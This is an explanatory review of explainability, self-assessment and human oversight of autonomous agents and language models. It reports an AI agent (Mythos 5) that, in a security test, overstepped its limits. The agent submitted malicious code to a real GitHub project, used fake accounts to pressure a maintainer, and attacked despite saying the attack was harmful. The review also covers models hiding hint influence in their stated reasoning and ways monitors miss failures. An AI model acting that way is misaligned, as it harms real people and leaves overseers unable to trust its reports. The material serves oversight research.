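Winikoff then ran an online study and analysed the responses of 104 people. Each person read about three actions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation for all six actions.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | Which kind people preferred |
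|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | contrastive |
| Robot mixes the ingredients by hand | It has no mixer | contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | full |
| Drone with a low battery flies to a charging station | It was not at the charging station | full |
| Drone hands over supplies | It is with the responder and holds the undelivered supplies | no clear preference |
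| Drone flies to the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | no clear preference |

The explanation of the flip assumed that the alternative was to toss the pancake in the air, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that people preferred the full version because they hadn't thought of tossing the pancake. The explanation of the flight to the charging station left out the low battery, which most people would consider the main reason.

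Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with a median about half a point higher on a five-point scale for both machines. The evidence on understanding is weaker, because people who read contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of the six cases. With six tests, there is about a one-in-five chance that luck alone would produce at least one result this strong. The study also didn't test whether people actually understood the system. The two groups rated the explanations' quality and level of detail similarly.

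In the spatula and low-battery cases, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised trust compared with no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can undermine confidence.

Two of the drone's full explanations may also have reduced trust in it, because they mentioned a task to guide a first responder when the drone had agreed to deliver supplies. Every action in the study was sensible, so the results don't show whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a bad decision.

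### Where the record stops

An explanation from a trace is guaranteed to be faithful to the agent's decision program, because it gives the beliefs and plans the agent used. This guarantee does not cover the perception that supplies those beliefs. Koeman and colleagues' rules, for example, explain a belief that came from the sensors with the single word "percept".

Suppose the rescue robot recognises objects with a neural network, and the network mistakes a person covered in dust for rubble. The trace will show that the robot tried to lift the "rubble" because it believed there was rubble at square (5,5). If the operator asks why it believed this, the answer is that it perceived rubble. Both answers are faithful, but neither reveals the mistake. If the robot stored the camera image with the belief, the operator could see that the object was a person, but not why the network got it wrong.

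The preferences stated in a contrastive explanation can also be unfaithful. If two options were available, Winikoff's method infers that the agent preferred the one it chose. But by default, a Gwendolen agent uses the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. For such an agent, "I preferred my own card" would be a reconstruction, and the real reason would be that one plan came before another in the file. Winikoff notes that designers can add to the tree information about how each option affects what the agent values, which allows a more precise reason. Even then, the explanation is faithful only if the agent uses those values to choose.

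### The stated reasoning of language models

A language model uses a neural network for every step from reading the question to producing the answer, and it keeps no log of its beliefs and plans. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text is an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint.

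Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the early tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints could systematically change models' answers without appearing in their stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

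Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints about what the user believed and 35.5 per cent for the least acknowledged kind. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

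A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a user who reads just the answer will often miss the hint's influence. These figures depend on how researchers count acknowledgements. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

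In a method called Faithful CoT, the language model translates the question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. Anyone can check how the program led to the answer, so that part of the reasoning is certain. But the program doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, which is the same gap as in the robot's perception. Young notes that the method also doesn't work for open-ended questions that no one can translate into a program.

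### Whether an explanation helps people predict the model

Newer models are less susceptible to planted hints, and a hint that doesn't affect the answer can't show whether the explanation is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should.

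In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for another patient, whose description differs in no more than two features. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers calculate

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of the 20 percentage points still available, or 30 per cent.

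The team tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Each model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11 to 36.5 per cent. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict. But for Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with the actual 35.6 per cent.

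The explanations could also mislead. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle was a good justification for the first choice, but it can't have been the whole reason. The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

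To test whether the explanations contained private information, the team replaced each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes still produced about nine-tenths of the original gain, so most of the benefit came from reasoning that another good model could supply. The rest may reflect access to internal states, as Mayne and colleagues suggest. But similarity alone could explain the advantage, an objection Song and colleagues raised about self-prediction.

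These predictors were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth also asked people to make the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train models to give faithful explanations, using the results of experiments on the network as the correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to describe another copy that they left unchanged.

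In one task, the copy had to predict whether the original's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. In another task, the researchers gave the original the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its internal activations with those for "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the output would change, for instance from France to Italy. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the original was Qwen3-8B.

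| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a very large difference, and Qwen explained itself better than Llama did. In a third task, explainers described what kind of text activates a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, its predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen scored 70.3. Because Llama 3 8B did as well as the copy, the advantage in this task seems to depend on having similar activations, not on being the same model. Li and colleagues warn that when the stakes are high, people should check such explanations against direct experiments on the model.

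Cheah and colleagues instead trained models to mention the factors that affected their answers in their ordinary explanations. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". Training rewards the model for mentioning an added word that changed its answer, or for leaving out one that didn't.

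The researchers measured the correlation between whether an addition changed the model's answer and whether the model mentioned it. Half of the test additions had changed the answer, and a model that mentioned all or none of them would score 0. For added words, training raised the score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. For added opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the scores were 0.664 and 0.607. If a model wrongly mentions additions as often as it wrongly omits them, a score of 0.664 means that it is correct in about 83 per cent of cases.

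In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. The models got much better at this but still didn't mention the additions in their explanations. (The paper gives exactly the same two scores for opinions in this experiment, so one pair may be a copying error.) A model can thus learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it, much as some models don't report injected concepts that their middle layers detect.

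The gains from training on explanations have two main limits. First, the researchers checked which additions changed the answer only before training, so the models may partly have changed their decisions to fit their explanations. Second, the training carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to a different kind of influence. Llama scored only 0.178 on opinions after training on added words, and there was no similar effect in the reverse order or in Qwen. Developers who want explanations to reveal another influence may therefore have to train for it separately, which they can do only if they already suspect it exists.

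## How people set limits on an agent that assesses itself

A delivery robot's competence is how well it can do a task, such as getting through an office door without breaking anything, while its authority is what people allow it to do. A robot with a master key and a good arm can enter every office in a building, but its owner may allow it into only three. The robot can estimate its competence from past attempts, but it still needs permission to enter the other offices, however often it has succeeded and however well it can explain why it opened a door.

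Designers can easily let an agent's estimate of its own ability decide what it may do alone, without meaning to. Suppose a robot must get a person's approval each time it crosses a road, and its designer adds a rule that it may cross alone once it estimates its chance of crossing safely at 95 per cent or more. The robot logs 200 safe crossings, raises its estimate to 99 per cent and stops asking. But the person had refused every request on icy days, so all 200 crossings took place on dry roads. The robot can't learn this from its log because its sensors can't detect black ice. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses black ice as an example of such a hazard. The robot's estimate is about right for dry roads but far too high for icy ones, and the rule now lets it cross icy roads without the person who had been preventing accidents.

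An error in the other direction would only have made the robot ask too often. A self-model can therefore reduce what an agent does alone, for example by making it ask for help when its estimate is low, but only a person should be able to increase it. That person can consider a self-confidence score like the doughnut truck's, but a high score shouldn't trigger the increase automatically.

People can also grant authority in degrees. The PACT scale (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), developed in Britain for military aircraft, has six levels, which can differ from task to task:

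| PACT level | What the computer may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only what the pilot commands |
| 1 | Give advice when the pilot asks |
| 2 | Give advice unasked |
| 3 | Give advice, and act if the pilot authorises it |
| 4 | Act unless the pilot revokes the action |
| 5 | Act without the pilot's involvement |

### Choosing a level of autonomy

PACT doesn't determine which level suits which situation. Connor Basich, Shlomo Zilberstein and colleagues designed a system that works this out from experience, in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). A competence-aware system combines three models:

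- The domain model is a Markov decision process with costs instead of rewards. It gives the probability T of reaching each new state when the robot acts by itself.
- The autonomy model contains the levels of autonomy and, for each state and action, the set of levels that people permit. The system can never choose a level outside this set.
- The human feedback model estimates how the person will respond at each level, what that costs the person, and the probability H of reaching each new state if the person takes control.

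The system searches for the policy with the lowest expected cost. For each state, the policy gives an action and the level at which to perform it.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, describe a version with four levels and a rule for predicting what happens at each. Suppose that a robot crossing a road alone reaches the other side 90 per cent of the time and otherwise stalls in the road, while a person at the controls always gets it across. The person approves 70 per cent of requests to cross and takes over in 20 per cent of the crossings that they supervise. The rule then gives these probabilities:

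| Level | Rule for the next state | Across | Stalled | Still at the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: a person performs the action | H | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: a person approves it first | P(approval) × T + P(disapproval) × no change | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 2: a person watches and can override | P(no signal) × T + P(override) × H | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3: no person is involved | T | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

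For level 2, for example, the robot crosses undisturbed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the person takes it across with probability 0.2, for a total of 0.92.

Supervision hardly seems to help here, because under the rule an override is equally likely whether or not the robot is about to stall. A good supervisor would step in mainly when something was going wrong. If the 20 per cent of crossings with an override included every one that would have ended in a stall, the robot would always get across. Representing this would require the robot's description of its state to include the warning signs the supervisor reacts to.

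Basich and colleagues define a system's "competence" for an action as the level with the lowest expected cost, given full knowledge of how the person responds. This is a different use of the word, because the level depends on the person's opinion of the robot as well as on the robot's ability. A robot that never fails could have low competence in this sense if a nervous supervisor keeps stopping it.

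### Learning from approvals and overrides

The system isn't given the probabilities of the person's responses in advance, so it estimates them from the responses it receives. Suppose that each request for approval takes 3 units of the person's time, watching a crossing takes 1, and overriding the system adds another 10. The person approves 90 per cent of requests, and the system asks again after each refusal. Approval then takes an average of 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 units per crossing. Supervision takes an average of 1 + 10 × P(override), which is less than approval takes if the person overrides fewer than about 23 per cent of crossings.

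If the person overrides four of the first ten supervised crossings, the robot estimates the cost of supervision at 5 units and goes back to asking for approval. The four overrides may have been bad luck, but the robot can correct its estimate only by trying supervision again, because overrides happen only under supervision.

But trying a level with less human control can be dangerous, so *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* uses gated exploration, in which a person must permit a new level before the system tries it. If the robot calculates that crossing unsupervised would save time, it can ask for permission, but it can't permit the new level itself.

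The paper also proves that the system eventually operates at its best level in every state, whatever its first guess about how the person will respond. The proof assumes that the person's responses follow fixed probabilities and, as is usual for such results, that the system keeps receiving feedback on all the relevant combinations of state, action and level. With gated exploration, people must also permit the best level at some point.

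This result describes the long run and doesn't limit the number of mistakes along the way. It also assumes fixed probabilities for human feedback, which is a strong assumption because people get tired, change shifts and come to trust a machine. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting the feedback depend on context, such as which operator is on duty, and proves the same kind of convergence.

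*Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) reports that, in a simulated driving task, the car needed only about 30 runs and 50 feedback signals to reach its best level in every state it could get into. The expected cost of a run fell from about 25 to about 10.

The other main test used a simulated package-delivery robot, whose difficulties came from the limits of its domain model. The robot judged a crosswalk only by the number of vehicles nearby, while the person who approved its crossings might also consider visibility, the weather and the time of day. Two situations that looked identical to the robot could therefore get opposite answers, and the best it could do was treat the person as unpredictable.

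*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* uses this apparent randomness to find features missing from the model. The method assumes that people answer consistently, apart from a little noise. If the system can't predict any response to an action with enough confidence, it searches its unused sensor data for a feature that separates approvals from disapprovals. For example, a robot might get approval to open a closed door half of the time. Once it includes the door's size, it finds that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one. In the simulation, the robot that could add features identified the ones the person was using. It then predicted the person's responses better and completed its deliveries more efficiently than a robot with a fixed set of features.

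There is much less evidence from real vehicles. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues earlier tested a related system, which detects situations its main program can't handle and switches to special routines for them. They report that it was effective both in simulation and on a working prototype car. Basich mentions a test of an early competence-aware system on a prototype vehicle but gives no results from it. Basich and colleagues describe the vehicle testing in their 2022 paper as preliminary. The figures of 30 runs and 50 signals therefore show how fast the method learns from a simulated person with stable habits, and a human supervisor in traffic may be harder to learn from.

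The system also learns less about itself than its name suggests. Basich and colleagues assume that the domain model is already correct, so feedback changes only the estimates of what the person will do, and not T. If a wheel weakens, the robot still estimates its chance of crossing at 90 per cent. More frequent overrides would make it more cautious under supervision, but nobody can override it at level 3, so the method gives it no reason to return to a lower level.

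*Competence-Aware Path Planning Via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that learns to recognise when its own perception is likely to be wrong. It can use this ability in places it has never visited. Earlier planners needed either a list of known causes of failure or separate failure statistics for each location.

### When the person is mistaken

The feedback model predicts what a person will do, which may differ from what the person ought to do. Errors towards caution waste time because the robot keeps asking for help it doesn't need. Errors towards leniency are more dangerous, and they may not show up in the robot's data.

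Suppose that 10 per cent of a robot's crossings are unsafe, and that an attentive supervisor overrides all of these and no others. The override rate is 10 per cent. It could fall to 2 per cent in two ways:

- The robot improves, so that only 2 per cent of its crossings are unsafe, and the supervisor still stops them all.
- The robot stays the same, but the supervisor becomes bored and stops only a fifth of the unsafe crossings.

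The feedback is the same in both cases, so in both the system learns that supervision now takes less effort because overrides are rare. Gated exploration also fails if the person who permits new levels looks only at the override rate. That person needs independent evidence, such as a count of near misses or a sample of crossings that someone else has reviewed.

A supervisor's inattention can also mislead a robot that is searching for features missing from its model. If a tired supervisor approves some requests almost at random, the answers look inconsistent, just as they do when the model lacks a feature. The robot might then find a feature that happens to fit the errors, such as the time of day, and learn that it is more likely to get approval late in a shift. This would help it predict the supervisor's answers accurately but not judge whether an action is safe.

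If a supervisor makes the same mistake every time, the feedback doesn't reveal it. For example, if a supervisor wrongly believes that the robot has winter tyres and always approves crossings on ice, the robot will predict every approval correctly. Basich suggests standard criteria for feedback, or training supervisors before the system starts learning from them. He proposes these measures for fleets of vehicles with many supervisors, whose differences would otherwise give the shared model inconsistent feedback, but they would also reduce errors by a single supervisor.

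Human limits can still be useful. A person who forbids crossings in freezing weather protects the robot even though it can't detect the danger or represent the reason for the rule. Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage of their design that people can impose limits based on knowledge the system doesn't have.

### Checking every decision in advance

Learning from feedback shows how an agent behaved in the situations that came up, but for some requirements, people want to know before the first flight that the agent will never make a certain decision. A model checker can establish this if the agent is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) program.

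Dennis and colleagues start by listing every perception that the program can receive. The checker then works through all their possible combinations:

1. It runs the agent's program one step at a time and tests the requirement in each state.
2. When the sensors could report different things, it follows each possibility in turn.
3. When it reaches a state that it has already examined, it doesn't explore it again.
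4. If a state violates the requirement, it stops and prints the steps that led there.
5. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the requirement holds in every possible run.

The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of perceptions and steps. Three yes-or-no perceptions have 2³ = 8 combinations, so if they can all change at every step, four steps allow 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences. Checking a program with many perceptions can therefore take hours or days.

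In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues applied the method to the Executive, an agent written in Gwendolen that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft from one airport to another. It repeatedly requests information from seven other programs, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor that detects nearby aircraft, and decides when to taxi, take off, change course and land. The researchers formalised 23 requirements, some from the Rules of the Air (the regulations pilots must follow) and others from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot does.

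One rule requires two aircraft that are approaching head-on to turn right. The researchers expressed it as

□(B intruder → ◇B avoiding).

Here, □ means "at every moment", B means "the Executive believes that", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The formula therefore requires that whenever the Executive believes another aircraft is on a collision course, it must believe, then or later, that it has begun an emergency avoidance manoeuvre. The checker confirmed that this always holds.

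### What the proof leaves out

The formula doesn't mention turning right. When the Executive begins the manoeuvre, the route planner chooses the turn and the flight control system carries it out, and the proof assumes both work correctly. It also assumes the sensor detects every intruder. If the sensor misses one, the Executive never forms the belief, so the aircraft can satisfy the requirement and still crash. The phrase "at some later moment" sets no time limit, so an agent that waited too long would also satisfy the formula.

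To check the rule that aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, the researchers had to add a simple physical model. It included the position, speed and heading of the Executive's aircraft and of one intruder flying straight at it. The checker found that the rule held for every sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres, in steps of 1 metre.

Webster and colleagues compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest range, the aircraft passed each other at 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly. After the researchers gave them a realistic rate of turn, the distance fell to 929 feet. All these distances satisfy the rule, but both versions of the model overestimated the gap. That is dangerous because if the simulator had shown a gap of 400 feet, which breaks the rule, the model could still have shown one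 that satisfied it.

Making the model more realistic can also reduce what the proof covers. The first check used only whether the sensor reported an intruder, so the checker could try both possibilities in every situation. The physical model covers one kind of encounter, in which the intruder approaches head-on at the same constant altitude. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models, from abstract to detailed.

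Model checking also found a fault in the Executive's beliefs about itself. The researchers had required that the agent eventually delete every belief about its fuel level, so that old readings could not accumulate. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in each flight but deleted it after only two of them. It could therefore believe it had two different amounts of fuel, and might approve a route based on the wrong one. Simulated flights had not exposed the fault because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. The checker found it in under six minutes, and the researchers corrected it by adding one deletion to one plan.

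Another of the 23 requirements concerns authority directly. An aircraft may not taxi without clearance, which the researchers expressed as

□(B taxying → B clearance given).

The proof shows that the Executive never believes it is taxying unless it believes it has clearance. However, one of the Executive's plans accepts the content of any message from another agent as a belief. A false message that clearance had been given would therefore let the aircraft taxi without permission, even though the proven requirement would still hold. A proof about beliefs can show that an agent stays within the authority it believes it has, but something outside the agent has to make sure that this belief is true.

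### Monitoring the assumptions

Because so much depends on the assumptions, Dennis and colleagues recommend writing them as explicit statements about what the agent may perceive. Another program, called a runtime monitor, can then check these statements while the system operates. In 2018 Angelo Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues proposed using a single description of the environment for both model checking and runtime monitoring, so that both rely on the same assumptions. The model checker explores every sequence of events that the description allows, and the monitor raises an alarm if a real sequence falls outside it.

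For the Executive, monitors could work like this:

| Assumption behind the proof | What a monitor could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor detects aircraft at 5,096 metres or more | The distance at which each aircraft first appears | An aircraft that never appears |
| The planner's avoidance routes turn right | The direction of each route before the aircraft follows it | A right turn that is too shallow |
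| Fuel readings are current | The time of each reading | A new reading from a faulty gauge |

An alarm means that the proof no longer gives a reason to expect safe decisions, so the system needs some other protection, even if no accident is about to happen. It might hand control to a pilot, drop to a level of autonomy with more supervision, or stop. Opportunity's slip check stopped the rover when the assumption that its wheels would grip turned out to be false.

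Designers have to prepare a safe response for each alarm, because a rover on firm ground can easily stop but an aircraft in flight cannot. They also have to choose how sensitive the monitor should be. If the limit is too strict, the system will keep handing control to people for no good reason, and they may start to ignore the alarms. A monitor can react only to events it can observe, so it misses the most serious failure in the table, an aircraft that the sensor never reports.

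### When the agent revises itself

An agent that updates its self-model may change the program that the checker examined. Whether it needs a new proof depends on what it changes. Suppose the Executive's sensor deteriorates and the agent lowers its estimate of the range from 6,000 metres to 5,500. The checker has already examined that value, so the result for the 500-foot rule still applies. If the range falls to 4,000 metres, the result no longer applies. Similarly, a patrol robot that changes its belief about whether a path is blocked needs no new proof, as long as the checker tried both possibilities.

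Patching a plan is different because the plans are part of the program. Suppose a patrol robot must never enter a laboratory while people are working there, and its original route from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1 avoids the laboratory. The direct path becomes blocked, and the robot finds a patch that goes through waypoint 3, inside the laboratory. If it follows the patch while people are working there, it will break the rule even if every belief behind the patch is correct.

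The obvious remedy is to run the model checker again before the robot uses the patch, but this can be slow. For the Executive, the check that confirmed a one-line correction to the fuel plan took almost two hours, and it covered only one requirement. If all 23 requirements took as long, checking them one after another would take about 45 hours. Webster and colleagues ran these checks in 2012, and computers are faster now, but the number of possibilities still grows exponentially with the number of perceptions. A robot in a blocked corridor can perhaps wait that long, but an aircraft can't.

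Designers could instead check likely patches before the agent starts work and allow it to use only those. The agent could then switch plans immediately, but the number of combinations grows quickly here too. If each of ten actions has three possible replacements, there are 4¹⁰, or just over a million, versions of the program. The agent also can no longer handle problems nobody foresaw, which was the main reason for letting it revise itself.

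Checking only the part that has changed would take less work. Dennis and colleagues already verify systems of several agents this way, by proving properties of each agent separately and combining the results. If a patch has the same preconditions and effects as the action it replaces, any part of the proof that relies only on those effects remains valid. The repair method used by Stringer's agent helps because it searches for patches that reproduce all the old effects. But a patch can do that and still take an unacceptable route, as the route through the laboratory also ends at waypoint 1. Requirements about what must never happen on the way therefore need a separate check of every step in the patch.

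Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, go further and propose that a system should help certify itself after deployment. Normally, a regulator certifies a system before use by accepting evidence that it meets its requirements. A self-certifying system would recheck whether it still meets them as its condition and surroundings change. This could keep the evidence up to date, but it raises the same problem as the robot that granted itself permission to cross the road. The design is safe only if the agent can't alter the requirements or the program that checks whether they are met, and if a failed or unfinished check reduces the agent's authority.

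Basich's proposal for modified systems requires no new proofs. After a change, the system could return to a lower level of autonomy in every situation the change affects, then regain its former level through new feedback. This would take human time. A car that had needed 50 signals to learn its best levels might need many of them again after each update, and it is hard to tell in advance which situations an update affects. If a machine revised itself every week, people might end up supervising it permanently.

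### Keeping permissions away from a language model

A model checker needs a program with explicit beliefs and plans. It can't work through every possible decision of a language model, so designers of language-model agents have more reason to enforce limits from outside. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, the 2026 proposal for agents that consult and update a written self-model, keeps the agents' permissions in a separate system, which runs under a different administrator account and, where the risks are high, on a different computer.

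The self-model contains a description of the agent's tools and authority, which the agent needs for planning. But when the agent tries to act, the outside system checks the action against its own signed rules and blocks anything they don't permit. An agent that wrote "I may send payments" into its self-model would try to send payments and fail. The outside system also issues passwords and keys that expire quickly and cover only narrow purposes. It blocks an action if a rule is missing, a key has expired or the record of the agent's actions is incomplete.

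Changes to the model's authority are asymmetric, as in the road-crossing example. A switch to a more restricted mode can take effect immediately, but a switch to a freer one needs the owner's approval through a channel the model doesn't control.

The proposal describes a design but reports no implementation, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work. Even if the outside system never fails, it controls actions one at a time, so an agent might combine several permitted actions into something its owner would have refused. The agent also writes its own requests for more authority, which the owner must approve or refuse. An owner who knows the agent's abilities mainly from what it writes about itself may approve a request because of the same mistaken self-assessment that the separation was meant to contain.

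## Whether self-models improve human oversight

The people who set an agent's limits need to know what it can do, and its self-model is one place to get that information. The argument for using it has five premises:

1. People cannot judge an unfamiliar machine's limits without help.
2. The machine's self-model tracks those limits.
3. The machine's reports reflect the self-model that guides its actions.
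4. Overseers make better decisions when they have the reports.
5. The self-model adds no risk that outweighs this gain.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a rover might estimate its wheel slip accurately and report it honestly, but the operator might have stopped reading the reports.

### Judging a machine without help

Someone who watches a colleague do one job can usually guess what else that colleague could do. Israelsen and colleagues argue that this skill doesn't carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in ways that people don't. They compare the problem to hiring, where an interviewer combines measured performance with a feel for people. That feel is of little use in judging a route planner. They argue from everyday experience and offer no experiment to support the claim.

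Firmer evidence shows that people misjudge what a machine has just done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several cases. In one from 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it. The viewers rated these attempts highly, which trained the hand to place itself there instead of grasping the ball. In a later study, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

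Lang and Forré propose a remedy that needs no self-model. If the trainers know what the viewer believed, they can credit the good mark to the believed behaviour instead of the actual one. The viewer's mark is the sum, over all the features that matter, of

(how strongly the viewer believes the feature is present) × (how much the viewer values it).

Suppose the viewer gives a mark of 1 and believes that the hand grasped the ball. The program then infers that grasping is worth 1 and gives no credit for hovering in front of the ball. The inference is ambiguous if the viewer always believes that the hand both grasped and lifted the ball, because a mark of 2 could mean that each action is worth 1 or that lifting alone is worth 2. Even a perfect version of this method would reveal only what people want the hand to do, not whether it can.

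People can also learn a machine's limits by testing it and keeping records. A rover's record of crossing sand ripples is useful whether or not the rover has a model of itself, and where testers can reproduce the working conditions, such a record may be all an overseer needs. A self-model adds more when the machine has information its operator lacks. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describe a ground vehicle whose sensors detect the craters and debris around it, but whose radio link is too slow to send all of that information to its operator at a distant command centre. The operator has to decide whether to let the vehicle drive, and records of earlier missions don't show the craters it now faces.

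### Whether the self-model is right when it matters

The calibration results give this premise mixed support. Language models have some information about which questions they can answer, but software agents were far too confident about work they had finished.

A self-model can also be wrong about the agent's situation, sometimes because people supplied false information. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. The testers told Claude, the company's AI model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems it reached were real. Its description of its situation was easy to read and affected its actions, but Claude did not correct that description in response to the evidence.

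A self-model is likely to be least accurate in conditions its designers did not foresee, which is when overseers most need it. This is a serious problem for the argument that self-models improve oversight. Engineers can partly address it by leaving a wide margin between what a task requires and what the self-model predicts the machine can deliver, a design principle that Israelsen and colleagues adopt. Suppose a robot needs 20 minutes of battery life to get home, and its gauge may read up to 50% too high. A reading of 25 minutes could mean that fewer than 17 remain. If the operator calls the robot back when the gauge reads 40 minutes, it will still have at least about 27.

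A safety margin works only against errors whose size someone can estimate. An agent's belief that it has no internet connection is either true or false, so a margin can't guard against its being wrong, and the only protection is to check the connection from outside the agent.

### A model that called its attack harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on several agents, one of them based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the task was to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states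 in its account of the investigation that the attack did no real-world harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's security team discovered the problem from unusual data transfers, without relying on anything the agents reported about themselves.

AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. Editing the summary to state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

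*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a technical report from AISI (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

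The replays are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they may seem, because the researchers asked whether the attack would be harmful and whether the target was real, which are mainly questions about the maintainer. Testing self-knowledge would mean asking the model whether it was about to attack and comparing its predictions with what it then did. A model that correctly predicted that it would attack in 83 per cent of cases would have an accurate self-model and still be dangerous.

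The results don't clearly show lying either. In the runs where it continued, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. That reasoning was consistent with the attack, but both conflicted with the answer the model gave when asked. The answer therefore did not reflect whatever guided the action, so the premise about reports fails in this case. An overseer who had asked and trusted the answer would have expected the model to stop.

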